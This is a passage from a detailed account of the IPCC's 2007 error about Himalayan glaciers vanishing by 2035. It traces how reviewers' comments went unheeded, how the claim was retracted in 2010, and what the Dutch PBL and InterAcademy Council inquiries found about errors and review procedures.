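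Suam Kim, of Pukyong National University, sent two comments asking the authors to delete the table of glacier retreat and the reference to it. He gave no reason. The authors dismissed each as an "Irrelevant editorial comment" and kept the table, which they needed to support their comparison with the rest of the world.

The draft section ended by asking whether the Ganga, the Indus, the Brahmaputra and other rivers of northern India, which supply water to hundreds of millions of people, would become seasonal. In the last of the six comments, Toufiq Siddiqi, who worked for an environment and energy group, wrote that the authors should try to give at least a partial answer. This was a sensible request, but it led them to write in the printed version, without citing a source, that current trends suggest these rivers "could likely become seasonal rivers in the near future".

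Other reviewers doubted whether the glacier section belonged in the chapter. It was one of two case studies, and the other covered Asia's large river deltas. Xiuqi Fang, of Beijing Normal University, called both unsuccessful because they did not separate the effects of climate change from other causes. Louis Lebel, of Chiang Mai University, wanted the authors to explain why they had chosen them. Govindarajan Srinivasan, of the India Meteorological Department, suggested removing the case studies if the rules allowed it. The authors refused, saying that case studies were important for showing the impacts of climate change.

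### The second draft, summer 2006

Comments on the second draft were due by 21 July 2006. Six of the twelve expert comments on the glacier section came from David Saltz of Ben-Gurion University. The table shows the authors' replies beside the text they printed. It omits Saltz's request to remove a stray "the".

| Comment | Reviewer | Request | Authors' reply | Printed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
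| E-10-461 | Saltz | Reword the comparison with the Swiss Alps | "Appropriate editing made" | Unchanged |
| E-10-462 | Fang | Say which region is meant | "South Asia" | Still "the region" |
| E-10-463 | Wong | Add retreat rates from outside Asia | "Revised the section" | Table still covers only the Himalayas |
| E-10-464 | Saltz | Delete the sentence on catastrophic rates | "Appropriate editing made" | Deleted |
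| E-10-465 | Saltz | Explain what "its" refers to | "Glaciers" | Unchanged |
| E-10-466 | Saltz | Explain how 100,000 km² can remain after disappearance | "Missed to clarify this one" | Unchanged |
| E-10-468 | Fowler | Take account of expanding glaciers in the Karakoram; cite four papers | Could not obtain them; "will consider in the final version" | No change; none cited |
| E-10-469 | Saltz | Correct the claimed acceleration of the Gangotri's retreat | "It's actually hard to tell" | Claim removed |
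| E-10-470 | Wong | Rephrase the sentences on meltwater in northern rivers | "Appropriate editing made" | Sentences removed |
| E-10-471 | Hanson | Only three references in the last six pages | "More references added" | Two added in this section |
| E-10-472 | Hanson | Only one reference in the section | "More references added" | Two added, one of them to WWF |

The authors acted on some of the comments, removing the most lurid sentence and some doubtful claims about hydrology. In some cases, as with the Gangotri, they did more than they had promised in their reply. But they acted on none of the three comments that addressed the passage's main point.

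Saltz's comment was the plainest: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." A reader needs no knowledge of glaciers to follow this objection. Whoever replied "Missed to clarify this one" had read it and knew that the contradiction was still in the text. Saltz's neighbouring comments were about commas, pronouns and stray articles, and the author working through the list may have taken this one for more copy-editing. That mistake could have let the comment go undiscussed. Under the instructions at the front of the file, chapter teams had to discuss every substantive comment by email or at a meeting in Cape Town, but could answer the rest with a single word or a tick.

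Poh Poh Wong, of the National University of Singapore, saw that the table could not support the comparison with other parts of the world, and he asked for rates from the Alps or the Arctic. Collecting these figures would have meant looking at the literature on glaciers worldwide, which Working Group I was summarising at the time. The reply to his comment, "Revised the section", implies that somebody had done this.

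Hayley Fowler, of Newcastle University, came closest to a specialist's challenge. She had published on the climate of the Karakoram, at the western end of the mountains, and doubted that the chapter's claims about receding glaciers were true there. She cited measurements Hewitt published in 2005, which suggested that the very large Karakoram glaciers were expanding, and added that changes in rain, snow and temperature would explain this. But one of the four papers she cited, by Barnett and colleagues in *Nature*, warned that parts of the region might run out of water in the dry season if warming and melting continued for several more decades.

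The excuse that the papers were unavailable is hard to accept. Yale Climate Connections found that another section of the same chapter, as well as Working Group I's volume, cites at least one of the papers Fowler had suggested on glacier expansion. Either the author who answered her did not know what colleagues on the chapter were citing, or nobody searched thoroughly for the papers.

The comments about references did the most harm, though they were reasonable. Clair Hanson, who wrote them, worked for the Technical Support Unit and was one of the volume's editors. She was checking the whole chapter for gaps and sent similar notes about several other sections. The Co-chairs also complained in their general comments that some sections had very few references or none. The authors could satisfy such complaints by adding references of any quality, and one of the two they added here was to the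 WWF report. The additions made a passage that had rightly looked unsupported in both drafts appear to have a source.

In their comments on the first draft, the Co-chairs also complained that the chapter made "very general statements". They urged the chapter team to find quantitative results in the scientific literature, which policymakers were looking for, and named suitable papers on health, water and coastal flooding. But this pressure gave the team little reason to cut one of its more striking figures.

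Governments sent four comments on the section, two of them from Japan. According to Yale Climate Connections, Japan questioned how probable the melting was, a good question because the passage used no defined term for probability. The authors replied to both of Japan's comments that they had made appropriate revisions. They added "likely" before "shrink" in the passage's second sentence and left "very high" in the first.

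Adding "likely" made the passage worse. The authors had first written that the area "will shrink", so they sounded surer of the smaller loss than of the total one. After the edit, they sounded surer of the total loss. The edit also put an official term, meaning a probability above 66 per cent, into a sentence whose date and area were both wrong.

Banerjee and Collins compared all 16 comments with the printed text. In eight cases the chapter's authors replied only that they had made revisions. In five of those eight the text had not changed, and in a sixth they had dealt with only one of two problems.

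### The load, and the people who were meant to check

The chapter received 1,553 comments and the volume 37,078, a little below the figure of 40,000 that the IPCC has given elsewhere. Overwork only partly explains how the chapter's authors handled these comments. The chapter had about 155 comments for each of its ten main authors, compared with more than 200 for each Lead Author across the volume. Only 22 comments, or about one in 70, were specifically about the glacier section. The authors had time to reply to them all, but often did not make the requested change.

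The Co-chairs saw the wider problem while there was still time to correct it. They wrote in bold type in their comments on the second draft that the authors "haven't properly paid attention to the review comments" and that the chapter had not advanced enough as a result. The authors answered, "Hopefully addressed this time". Elsewhere in the file, one of them wrote "What do we do here??" beside a long comment about mobile phones and the internet in Tajikistan.

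The two Review Editors, Murdiyarso and Nishioka, were the next check. The authors had to complete the file to the editors' satisfaction and return it by 8 December 2006, so the editors should have seen the reply in which the authors admitted missing a contradiction. The record does not show whether they read that reply or raised it with anyone.

The form on which Review Editors reported showed little about how carefully they had worked. Climate Audit's *IPCC Review Editors Comments Online*, a post on a blog critical of the IPCC, describes 43 reports from Working Group II, all but five of which consisted of the same form letter with "yes" beside three statements. These were that the review had properly followed the IPCC's principles, that the final draft confirmed this, and that the draft properly reflected scientific controversies. Review Editors could add comments but did not have to say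 which replies they had checked against the text.

### Kaser's warning

Kaser says that he noticed and reported the mistake in late 2006, some months before publication. Accounts differ on whom he told. Hood writes that Kaser notified his colleagues, while Banerjee and Collins write that he alerted the IPCC. Climate Audit's *Glaciers and Sunday in England* (2010) reproduces part of a Daily Mail article in which Kaser says he wrote to Lal and urged him to withdraw the claim. Lal said that he had never received the letter and that Kaser had not contacted any of the chapter's other authors either.

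None of these accounts reproduces the letter, so they cannot settle the matter. Both men may be telling the truth as they know it. The letter may have gone astray, or Kaser may have warned colleagues in Working Group I who never passed the warning to the Asia team. Lal could speak with authority about his own mail, but less so about that of nine other authors. Kaser gave these interviews three years after the event, when having warned the IPCC reflected well on him. But he was a Lead Author on this subject, and it is quite believable that he recognised the date as absurd as soon as he saw it.

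The timing of Kaser's objection matters more than the dispute, because reviewers' comments were due by 21 July. If Kaser had sent his objection by then, it would have been numbered and filed, the authors would have had to answer it, and anyone could read the answer today. By late 2006 that stage was over, and a private letter from one Working Group to another did not have to be filed, answered or made public.

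Kaser also told Hood that no glaciologist had objected earlier because everyone in the field was concentrating on Working Group I's volume, which was much more attractive to them. The record is consistent with this, since no lead author from Working Group I's chapter on snow and ice commented on the glacier section in either round. The IPCC had invited experts from all over the world to review the Asia chapter but had not made sure that any of them knew about ice.

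### How far the claim travelled

Skeptical Science's article correctly states that the year 2035 reached none of the report's summaries, but part of the passage did. In a footnote to its January 2010 statement, the IPCC (2010) acknowledged that Box TS.6 of the Technical Summary repeats part of the paragraph. The repeated part is the misdated fall in glacier area that PBL found there. Somebody had changed the exact year to a decade but kept the same area figures.

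Murdiyarso, one of the Technical Summary's Review Editors, had also overseen the Asia chapter and so had two chances to notice the figures. In *Statement by Review Editor*, Murdiyarso (2008) answered "yes" to every question about the Technical Summary, including whether it properly reflected scientific controversies.

The claim went no further, not even into the executive summary at the front of the Asia chapter. There, Cruz and colleagues expected faster melting to cause more floods and unstable slopes, and river flows to decrease as the glaciers receded. They gave this medium confidence and cited two earlier sections of the chapter, not the glacier case study. If the team had believed that the ice feeding these rivers would be gone in 28 years, that would have been one of the chapter's most important findings. Its absence from the summary suggests that the authors as a group had never weighed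 the sentence, though they may also have quietly doubted it.

The Summary for Policymakers follows the executive summary. Its passage on Asia (IPCC, *Asia*, 2007) projects that melting Himalayan glaciers will increase flooding and affect water resources "within the next two to three decades", and that river flows will decrease only afterwards, as the glaciers recede. If the glaciers were going to vanish by 2035, little or no ice would be left for that second stage. Governments approved the summary's wording line by line in April 2007, while chapter 10 of the same volume contained the incompatible date.

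## How the error was found and withdrawn, 2007 to January 2010

The IPCC published the Asia chapter in April 2007 and withdrew the 2035 date 33 months later. In the meantime, people with no particular reason to doubt the IPCC repeated it. In November 2008 Ajit Tyagi, the head of India's Meteorological Department, warned that the glaciers might disappear by 2035, according to *Himalayan glaciers 'melting away'* (2008), a report in the British newspaper Metro. MIT Technology Review used the date in a feature on geoengineering and had to point readers to a correction in its later report on the affair, *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010). The IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, also repeated the date, according to a BBC report that Cogley and colleagues cite in their letter to *Science*. They write that people, including Pachauri, had often repeated the claim in good faith.

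### Why nobody corrected it

Glaciologists could have stopped the claim, but by Kaser's account they were occupied with Working Group I's volume. He told MIT Technology Review that someone would have caught the error if even one of the many glaciologists on that volume had read Working Group II's carefully. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Kaser says he noticed the wrong date himself in late 2006, more than three years before the public correction he signed appeared.

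Some Indian scientists also knew the claim was wrong. Rajinder Ganjoo, who directed the Institute of Himalayan Glaciology at the University of Jammu, told The Christian Science Monitor that he and others had debunked a similar claim when the Indian parliament asked about it. They did not tell the press. "Perhaps we thought it was not important at the moment," he said, or perhaps the IPCC seemed "a big dinosaur". India had just over a dozen glaciologists. They had studied about 50 of some 9,500 Himalayan glaciers, and the government had classified decades of the data. The chairman of an Indian journalists' forum told the newspaper that scientists' superiors forbade them to speak to the media. Ganjoo would not say whether he had felt political pressure.

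### Raina's paper, November 2009

The first prominent challenge came from the Indian government in November 2009, when the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, released a discussion paper he had asked V. K. Raina to write. Raina, a former deputy director general of the Geological Survey of India, had worked on Himalayan glaciers since 1956. Ramesh wrote in the foreword that the paper did not represent the ministry's views, but he later used it against the IPCC.

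In *Himalayan Glaciers* (2009), Raina agreed that the glaciers were shrinking. Every glacier that Indian scientists had monitored over the last three decades of the twentieth century had lost mass overall. But he disputed the speed of their retreat. The Sonapani glacier had retreated by about 500 metres in a century and the Kangriz hardly at all. The Gangotri, which had been retreating by around 20 metres a year until 2000, was practically at a standstill between September 2007 and June 2009. He mocked an "imaginative prediction" that the Gangotri would be gone in 35 years. He also thought it premature to blame global warming for the retreat without many centuries of observations.

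That last demand was extreme and did not follow from his evidence. The Centre for Science and Environment's *Glaciating the climate debate* compares the paper with a then-unpublished report by another group working for the Indian government. The second group had the same findings on ice loss but reached a different conclusion about the climate.

Pachauri called the paper "unsubstantiated" and Ramesh's support for it "arrogant", according to *India arrogant to deny global warming* (2009), which draws on a Guardian interview. He also complained that it lacked peer review and had few scientific citations, and that its author had "retired years ago". The complaint about peer review was accurate, but it applied equally to the sources of the IPCC's own paragraph. Other specialists took Raina more seriously. *After climategate glaciergate* quotes a 13 November news story in *Science* in which Jack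 Shroder, a Himalayan glacier specialist at the University of Nebraska, said the IPCC had got the region "horribly wrong" by jumping to conclusions on too little data. Hasnain disagreed in the same story and accused the Indian government of an "ostrichlike attitude".

Raina's paper contained a serious mistake. He cited studies of the 2.5-kilometre Gara glacier showing that ice took a little over 300 years to travel from the upper snowfields to the snout, the glacier's lower end. From this he inferred that the snout might be responding to the climate of 300 years ago. By the same reasoning, the 30-kilometre Gangotri might be responding to the climate of 6,000 years ago, and the 74-kilometre Siachen to that of 15,000 years ago.

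Raina confused the age of the ice with how quickly a glacier reacts to climate. Ice at the snout may have fallen as snow centuries ago, but it melts in this summer's heat, so a run of warm years can shorten a glacier quickly. Kargel and colleagues put the response times of Himalayan glaciers mainly below 100 years. Cogley and colleagues called Raina's conjecture "no-less mistaken" than the IPCC's date. Raina had spent his career on glaciers but still made an elementary error about how they work, in a paper that no journal's referees had checked.

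### Cogley's search and the first reports

The *Science* story and Raina's paper prompted discussion among glaciologists, which led Graham Cogley to look up the IPCC's sources. His search led to Kotlyakov's text and Hasnain's unpublished report, which had to be retrieved from the files of the commission's former secretary. Cogley and three colleagues wrote to *Science*, and he alerted Fred Pearce.

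The BBC published Cogley's findings on 5 December. In *Himalayan glaciers melting deadline 'a mistake'* (Bagla 2009), Cogley said he was astonished that none of the chapter's ten authors had noticed the confusion of 2350 with 2035. Michael Zemp, of the World Glacier Monitoring Service in Zurich, knew of no study supporting the complete loss of the Himalayan glaciers even within the century. Murari Lal denied that the IPCC had its facts wrong, though he admitted that the chapter had relied on sources that were not peer-reviewed. Pachauri called Raina's study "voodoo science". When asked how the error could have happened, he replied, "I don't have anything to add on glaciers."

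Bagla introduced the story by saying that the Himalayan ice stores 12,000 cubic kilometres of water, the same inflated figure the IPCC had printed in the paragraph before the one he was exposing.

Few newspapers followed up the story. Climate reporters were busy with the Copenhagen summit and with emails that hackers had taken from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. Specialists kept working to correct the error. NASA had planned a press conference on soot and Himalayan ice for 14 December, and Kargel and colleagues feared that it would repeat some of the errors then in circulation. Seventeen scientists prepared slides to support Kargel, a guest on the panel, in saying that the glaciers would not vanish by 2035.

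Cogley had supposed that the IPCC's authors misread Kotlyakov. On 22 December John Nielsen-Gammon, the state climatologist of Texas, corrected this on his Houston Chronicle blog. He had found Down To Earth's 1999 article on an Indian website and concluded that the IPCC's authors had paraphrased it.

### January 2010

*New Scientist* returned to the subject early in January, when Lal was still defending the chapter. According to Oneindia (2010), he told the magazine that he "outright rejected" the idea that the IPCC was wrong, and that the authors "did exactly what was expected from them". Oneindia wrongly described him as a glaciologist.

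On 15 January TERI, the research institute that employed Pachauri, announced a joint project on glaciers. The press release, as quoted by Climate Audit, attributed to Pachauri a statement that by "predictions of scientific merit" the glaciers might melt away "in several decades". A reader of the blog pointed out that the release also quoted Hasnain, as a Distinguished Fellow of TERI. Hasnain, to whom everyone had traced the date, therefore worked at Pachauri's institute, and Pachauri could have asked him about it.

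The Sunday Times published its story two days later, and the IPCC then had to respond. On 18 January Pachauri promised that it would state its position within two or three days. The same day Ramesh told reporters in New Delhi that the claim was alarmist, according to Reuters' *India's environment minister slams the Nobel winning group IPCC claim on glaciers*. The Hindu quotes him as saying that it was "not based on an iota of scientific evidence" and that the health of the glaciers was "a cause of concern". Ramesh was right about the date. He also claimed broader vindication and held that no conclusive evidence linked the melting to global warming, but one bad paragraph in an IPCC report could not establish that.

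On 19 January Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, a vice-chairman of the IPCC, acknowledged the mistake to the BBC (Black 2010, *UN climate body admits 'mistake' on Himalayan glaciers*). The IPCC issued its formal statement the next day, and *Science* put the letter by Cogley and colleagues online.

### What the IPCC conceded

The IPCC's Chair and Vice-Chairs and the Co-chairs of its Working Groups issued the statement. They conceded that one paragraph "refers to poorly substantiated estimates" of how fast the glaciers were receding and when they would disappear. They said that the required standards of evidence had not been properly applied in drafting the paragraph, and they expressed regret. In the rest of the statement, they defended the Synthesis Report's general projection for mountain water supplies.

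The IPCC's statement did not mention the year 2035. Readers had to look up the section number in a footnote to learn which claim was at issue, and MIT Technology Review called Christopher Field, by then in charge of Working Group II, to make sure. The IPCC also did not call the date false. It used the phrase "poorly substantiated", which could describe a claim that later turns out to be true, whereas Cogley and colleagues wrote on the same day that the claim "is wrong". The IPCC did not offer a better estimate.

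The IPCC's statement also gave only one cause, the poor application of good procedures. It did not mention that the chapter had no glaciologist among its main authors, or that a reviewer had pointed out the contradiction in the text. The rule it quoted requires authors to review "the quality and validity of each source", but people who know nothing about glaciers would have trouble judging a report on them. On 23 January Pachauri repeated the official explanation at a press conference and refused to resign. *Glacier alarm 'regrettable error'* (Nair, 2010) reports that he spoke of "a regrettable error" that arose from "established procedures not being diligently followed", and that he saw some benefit in the greater awareness the forecast had created. *Glaciergate* (Carbon Brief, 2011) notes that some of those who wanted him to go, such as John Sauven of Greenpeace, were convinced of the danger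 of climate change.

Opinions differ on how quickly the IPCC acted. Cogley told Connor that it moved swiftly once it had the detailed critique. In *Himalayan glaciers are melting, mostly*, a message to colleagues, Kargel (2010) was also satisfied, and disliked the name "glaciergate" because it implied a conspiracy. But 46 days passed between the BBC's report and the IPCC's statement. Common Dreams (2010) mentions allegations that Bagla had told Pachauri of the problem before January. Bagla had certainly asked Pachauri to explain it, since he printed Pachauri's reply. The report itself took longer to correct. In early February, Banerjee and Collins could still download the section from the IPCC with no indication that it contained an error.

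### The charge of political motive

Four days after the retraction, the Mail on Sunday reported that Lal had admitted including the date purely to pressure world leaders. *Glacier scientist* (Rose, 2010) quoted him as saying that the authors expected highlighting the claim to influence politicians and "encourage them to take some concrete action". According to Rose, Lal also said he had known the WWF report was grey literature.

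Lal told Janet Raloff, for Science News' *Indian climatologist disputes charges over Himalayan projection*, that he had never said those words, and he disowned several other quotations in Rose's article. Raloff did not know which man to believe. Rose made at least one mistake elsewhere in the article, when he blamed WWF for the faulty division in the Pindari glacier's retreat rate, which WWF had got right. That mistake is a reason for some caution about his accuracy, but it hardly shows that he invented a quotation.

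Lal's account was not fully reliable either. He told Rose that his team had followed the procedures "to the letter" and would have included any information that undermined the claim, but the review file shows that Hayley Fowler had sent such information.

Even if Rose quoted Lal correctly, the words do not prove the charge. Lal would have been explaining why he gave prominence to a claim he believed. Rose quotes nothing to suggest that he knew it was false, which is different from knowing that its source had not been peer reviewed. The claim's placement also fits badly with a plan to frighten politicians. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, points out that it is absent from the Summary for Policymakers and the Synthesis Report, the parts that politicians read. The authors may well have been less critical of a dramatic figure because they wanted to be useful to governments, but the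 evidence does not support anything worse.

Lal told Science News that none of the chapter's authors was a glaciologist, so "we entirely trusted the findings" in the WWF report and the references behind it. He wanted the IPCC to stop letting deadlines override quality and to set up a formal way to correct errors after publication. He said that after almost 20 years of work for the IPCC, he wanted no more to do with it.

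### What glaciologists expected instead

The slides by Kargel and colleagues contain the fullest answer that specialists gave at the time. Their figures date from December 2009 and January 2010, so they are useful for judging the error against what was known that winter, but not as a current forecast.

Published measurements suggested that Himalayan glaciers were losing between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent of their area each year. At those rates, they would lose between 3 and 14 per cent of their area from 2007 to 2035. Ice loss seemed to have sped up after 1995, but it was in line with the global average. Cogley told Rose he guessed there would be "somewhat less ice in 2035 than there is now".

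The thickness of the ice gives another check. Kargel and colleagues assumed an average of 125 metres. To disappear in 35 years, glaciers that thick would have to thin by about 3.6 metres a year, and their thickest parts much faster. Glaciers around Mount Everest were thinning by about 0.4 metres a year.

They examined one case in detail, the Khumbu glacier below Everest, which has an estimated mean thickness of 175 metres. If its thinning sped up to a metre a year, most of the ice would last about 175 years. Lakes could shorten that considerably, because ice breaks up faster where meltwater collects on a glacier's tongue. Experience in Bhutan suggested that most of a tongue could disappear within 50 years once lakes began to grow. In that case, only a much reduced Khumbu glacier might remain by 2060. The highest ice would survive any plausible warming because it lies so far above the melting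 level. Kaser estimated, according to MIT Technology Review, that the region would have to warm by 18 degrees Celsius, and stay that warm, for the highest glaciers to melt.

The consequences for the great rivers were also milder than the chapter had suggested. Kargel and colleagues estimated that the Indus, Ganges and Brahmaputra together discharge about 1,263 cubic kilometres of water a year. If the glaciers thinned by half a metre a year, the lost ice would supply about 15 cubic kilometres, or 1.2 per cent of the flow. They expected faster melting to add another 1 or 2 per cent over the next few decades, and the flow to fall by several per cent within 50 to 100 years as the ice shrank. The Ganges would not dry up if its glaciers disappeared, because it depends mainly on the monsoon. The risk was much greater for people in the semi-arid valleys close to the ice, where meltwater makes up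 far more of the supply.

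## The two inquiries of 2010

When the IPCC withdrew the 2035 date, it conceded that one paragraph was unsound. Governments still did not know whether the 2007 report contained other claims like it, or whether the same procedures would let another into the next report. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) investigated the first question, and the InterAcademy Council investigated the second. They published their findings eight weeks apart, in July and August 2010.

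### How PBL traced the conclusions

The Dutch had their own reason to worry, because the IPCC's 2007 chapter on Europe had stated that 55 per cent of the Netherlands lies below sea level, when the correct figure is 26 per cent. On 28 January 2010 the Dutch parliament declared that the IPCC's reliability should be undisputed but was now in question, and asked for an update on climate science. The environment minister, Jacqueline Cramer, narrowed the request to possible errors in the eight regional chapters of Working Group II's volume. PBL then added the Synthesis Report's regional conclusions.

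PBL checked whether a reader could trace each conclusion back to adequate evidence, but did not reassess the science. Its reviewers were, in PBL's words, "scientifically educated policy analysts, who are not experts in climate-impacts science". They normally interpret IPCC reports for the Dutch government, so they read the text much as its intended readers would.

PBL's analysts pictured the 2007 report as a pyramid. Level 1 is the text of a chapter, level 2 the chapter's executive summary, level 3 the Technical Summary and level 4 Working Group II's Summary for Policymakers. Level 5 is the Synthesis Report, and level 6 is its own Summary for Policymakers. The works a chapter cites are level 0, and the works those cite are level −1. The tip is a table of 32 projected impacts, four for each of eight regions. The analysts started with the executive summaries and worked up to that table and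 down towards the sources. They sent their draft findings to the IPCC's authors, who replied over several rounds, and invited experts in the Netherlands to report errors through a website. About 40 reports came in within a month, but most concerned Working Group I's volume, which PBL was not examining.

PBL sorted errors by what it would take to correct them. A typing error, a wrong year or a badly phrased clause needs only an erratum, because nobody has to reconsider the science. Other errors require the authors to return to the literature and redo that part of the assessment, including their judgement of how likely the outcome is. PBL put the Dutch sea-level figure in the first class and the Himalayan date in the second. The Dutch sentence is correct once 55 is replaced with 26, but changing 2035 to 2350 would not correct the Himalayan one, because Kotlyakov's rough estimate for 2350 covered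 all the glaciers outside the polar regions.

PBL also treated wrong citations as errors. It reserved the milder label "comment" for seven other weaknesses, such as generalising from a single case, giving a judgement without explaining the reasoning, citing a document that nobody can find, and adding material after the last round of review.

### What PBL found

None of the 32 conclusions contained a significant error, but one contained a minor error. It projected that climate change would expose between 75 and 250 million Africans to increased water stress by 2020. The underlying study, by the hydrologist Nigel Arnell, gave a range for each of several parts of Africa, and the IPCC's authors had added up the low ends and the high ends. But the lowest figures for different parts of the continent came from different runs of a climate model, as did the highest, so the totals did not correspond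 to any single run. Arnell recalculated the range as 88 to 217 million. Arnell, a Lead Author of the volume's chapter on fresh water, had also thought the addition acceptable at the time.

PBL could not trace the information in seven of the 32 conclusions well enough to the chapters or their sources. It considered the problem major in three cases. One was a projected fall in livestock productivity across Latin America, for which the chapter had evidence only about cattle in Bolivia and Argentina.

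Another was the statement that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50 per cent by 2020. The IPCC's source was a policy institute's report, which relied on the official climate reports of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. Only Morocco's contained the figure, which applied to cereals in dry years. For normal years it gave a fall of 10 per cent. Morocco had taken the 50 per cent figure from a 2001 ministry study, but neither PBL nor the IPCC's authors could provide a copy. The statement also seemed to have been added to the chapter after the last review, and PBL could find no reviewer's comment that had prompted it.

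The Moroccan figure had a similar origin to the glacier date, but it was featured much more prominently, reaching the IPCC's highest-level summary. PBL did not class it as an error, partly because the authors could show that it was plausible, since yields in the three countries had fallen by nearly 70 per cent in some years between 2000 and 2006. PBL therefore reported no significant errors even though nobody could find the original evidence for at least one prominent claim.

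The third major case came from the Asia chapter, which also contained the glacier passage. The chapter concluded that less fresh water would be available across most of the continent by the 2050s. It combined evidence about total river flow with evidence about water per person, which falls as a population grows even if the rivers do not change. The same volume's chapter on fresh water projected more annual runoff in South, East and South-East Asia by 2100. PBL acknowledged that severe dry-season shortages can occur even if annual runoff increases, but such an increase does not support the claim of a general decline in available water.

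PBL also found a sourcing problem outside the glacier passage of the Asia chapter. The chapter's forecast of more forest fires in northern Asia cited only a conference paper, which was taken from a speech by a vice-minister in Russia's civil defence ministry and listed no references. The chapter authors replied that other literature, which they had not cited, supported the forecast.

PBL found one new significant error in the chapters themselves. The Africa chapter cited simulations of conditions at sea off southern Africa if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The simulations indicated that extreme wind and turbulence would become 50 to 60 per cent less frequent, but the IPCC reported this as a 50 to 60 per cent fall in the productivity of the fishery. It made the same mistake with a 10 per cent decline in average turbulence where anchovy spawn and a 3 per cent increase where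 they mainly feed. The study had not quantified the effect on the anchovy. The IPCC's authors eventually proposed an erratum without numbers, which said that the changes could reduce potential spawning but increase potential feeding by larvae.

PBL's analysts, who were not marine biologists, caught this mistake by comparing the sentence with its source. Anyone could have done the same without knowing how turbulence affects anchovy.

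Some misleading passages contained no wrong numbers. The Technical Summary listed 3,000 to 5,000 additional heat-related deaths a year in Australia by 2050 in a table of impacts scaled to temperature, although most of that increase would come from larger and older city populations. PBL estimated with a simple calculation that climate change would account for 1,000 to 3,000 of the deaths.

### The Dutch sea-level error

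The error that had alarmed the Dutch parliament came from PBL. In 2005 one of its staff, a Contributing Author to the Europe chapter, had supplied text saying that 55 per cent of the Netherlands lies below sea level. That figure is actually the share of the country at risk of flooding, made up of 26 per cent that lies below sea level and 29 per cent that is exposed to river flooding. Land along the Meuse and the Waal, well above sea level, nearly flooded in the mid-1990s.

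The chapter's authors had done what outsiders should do by taking a fact about Dutch geography from the Dutch agency responsible for advising on it, and PBL wrote that they were not to blame. Checking other sources might not have helped, because a 2005 commentary in *Nature* and a Dutch ministry's 2007 leaflet both put about 60 per cent of the country below sea level. Reviewers commented on the chapter without noticing the mistake. The glacier story prompted a journalist at the weekly *Vrij Nederland* to check what the IPCC had written about the Netherlands, and the journalist found the error. The IPCC issued a correction in April 2010.

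Bringing in the right experts does not always prevent errors. PBL had the relevant expertise in this case but still submitted an incorrect sentence. It concluded that an assessment needs to check basic data even when the source is authoritative. The damage was smaller than in the Himalayan case because the 55 per cent figure was real but wrongly described, and PBL could immediately supply the correct description.

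| Claim in the 2007 report | What the evidence supported | PBL's classification | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Himalayan glaciers gone, or shrunk by four-fifths, by 2035 | Losses of 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of their area a year | Major; needs reassessment | Technical Summary (area figures only) |
| 55 per cent of the Netherlands below sea level | 26 per cent below sea level; 55 per cent at risk of flooding | Major; erratum enough | Chapter |
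| Anchovy productivity down 50 to 60 per cent | Extreme wind and turbulence down 50 to 60 per cent | Major; erratum enough | Chapter |
| 75 to 250 million Africans under more water stress by 2020 | 90 to 220 million, after rounding | Minor; needs reassessment | Synthesis Report's Summary for Policymakers |

The affair had also led Dutch politicians to ask whether the country's flood defences needed rethinking. PBL answered that they did not, and estimated that melting Himalayan glaciers contributed about 2 per cent of the current rise in sea level.

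### Objections to the Dutch inquiry

PBL had ties to the IPCC. Its staff had written for several assessments, and it had hosted the Co-chair and support unit of Working Group III during the preparation of the 2001 and 2007 reports. L. A. Meyer, one of the two editors of PBL's inquiry, is also listed as an editor of Working Group III's 2007 volume. PBL disclosed its institutional ties in a footnote. It was examining a different Working Group's volume, and a committee of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences supervised its work for signs of prejudice. These safeguards were reasonable, but it was still awkward for PBL to investigate an affair to which it had contributed an error.

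Martin Parry, who had co-chaired Working Group II, told *Nature* that his authors were "certainly bemused" to have PBL question them when PBL had supplied the wrong information (Schiermeier, 2010, *Few fishy facts found in climate report*). Parry welcomed the discovery of the errors but disputed some details. The IPCC's authors stood by their figure for African water stress, which was curious because the corrected range came from Arnell himself.

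Parry also rejected PBL's complaint about emphasis. PBL had noticed that the 32 conclusions were nearly all negative, often gave only the worst end of a range, and left out benefits such as a likely gain in forest growth in northern Asia. Parry had explained to PBL that most of the main impacts are harmful, and that people can usually take advantage of the beneficial ones without help from governments. PBL accepted this as a legitimate way to choose conclusions, but thought readers needed to know about it. Its analysts admitted that they had taken the selection for alarmism until the authors explained it.

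Leonard Smith, a statistician at the London School of Economics, thought PBL had avoided the obvious word for the errors, "sloppy". He told Schiermeier that they were neither major flaws in the science nor attempts to deceive, and that copy editors and research assistants could have spotted many of them.

A more serious limitation is that PBL began with the summaries. The 2035 date was not in the chapter's executive summary or any of the 32 conclusions, so analysts would have had little reason to open the glacier section if it had not already been notorious. PBL said that it could not systematically check the chapters' main texts, so the one new significant error it found does not show how many there were. The inquiry is good evidence that such errors had not reached policymakers through the main summaries, but it provides much less evidence about the hundreds of pages behind them.

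PBL also made small mistakes of the kind it was looking for. It wrote in its results that the glacier error did not appear in the summaries, but in its annex it called the misdated area figures in the Technical Summary a major error. It described the Dutch error as one of two that had led to parliament's resolution in January, but elsewhere dated the discovery of that error to February.

### The InterAcademy Council's review

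In March 2010 Ban Ki-moon, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, and Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chairman, asked the InterAcademy Council to review how the IPCC works. The Council appointed a committee of twelve under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. The committee had four months, because governments needed its report by 30 August, before an IPCC meeting in October. It met three times, held some sessions in public, and gathered views from more than 400 people through interviews, written comments and a questionnaire. It also heard from critics of the IPCC such as John Christy of the University of Alabama, who said that Lead Authors do not always cite views they disagree with.

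The committee reviewed the IPCC's procedures and management. It did not examine climate science or whether the IPCC had represented that science correctly, so it could investigate how the glacier claim had gone uncorrected, but not whether there were other errors like it.

The Council used the glacier passage as a case study of the review process. This was possible because the IPCC keeps and publishes every comment and reply. The Council found that the authors had not carefully considered two thoughtful comments on the second draft, one about the contradiction in the text and the other about growing glaciers in the Karakoram. It also found that the Review Editors had not made sure that the authors dealt with the comments or that the chapter reflected the controversy over the Karakoram. When the Council looked up the papers that the second reviewer had recommended, it found two peer-reviewed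 articles that were at least more cautious than the chapter. It added that the Lead Authors had not properly evaluated their grey literature.

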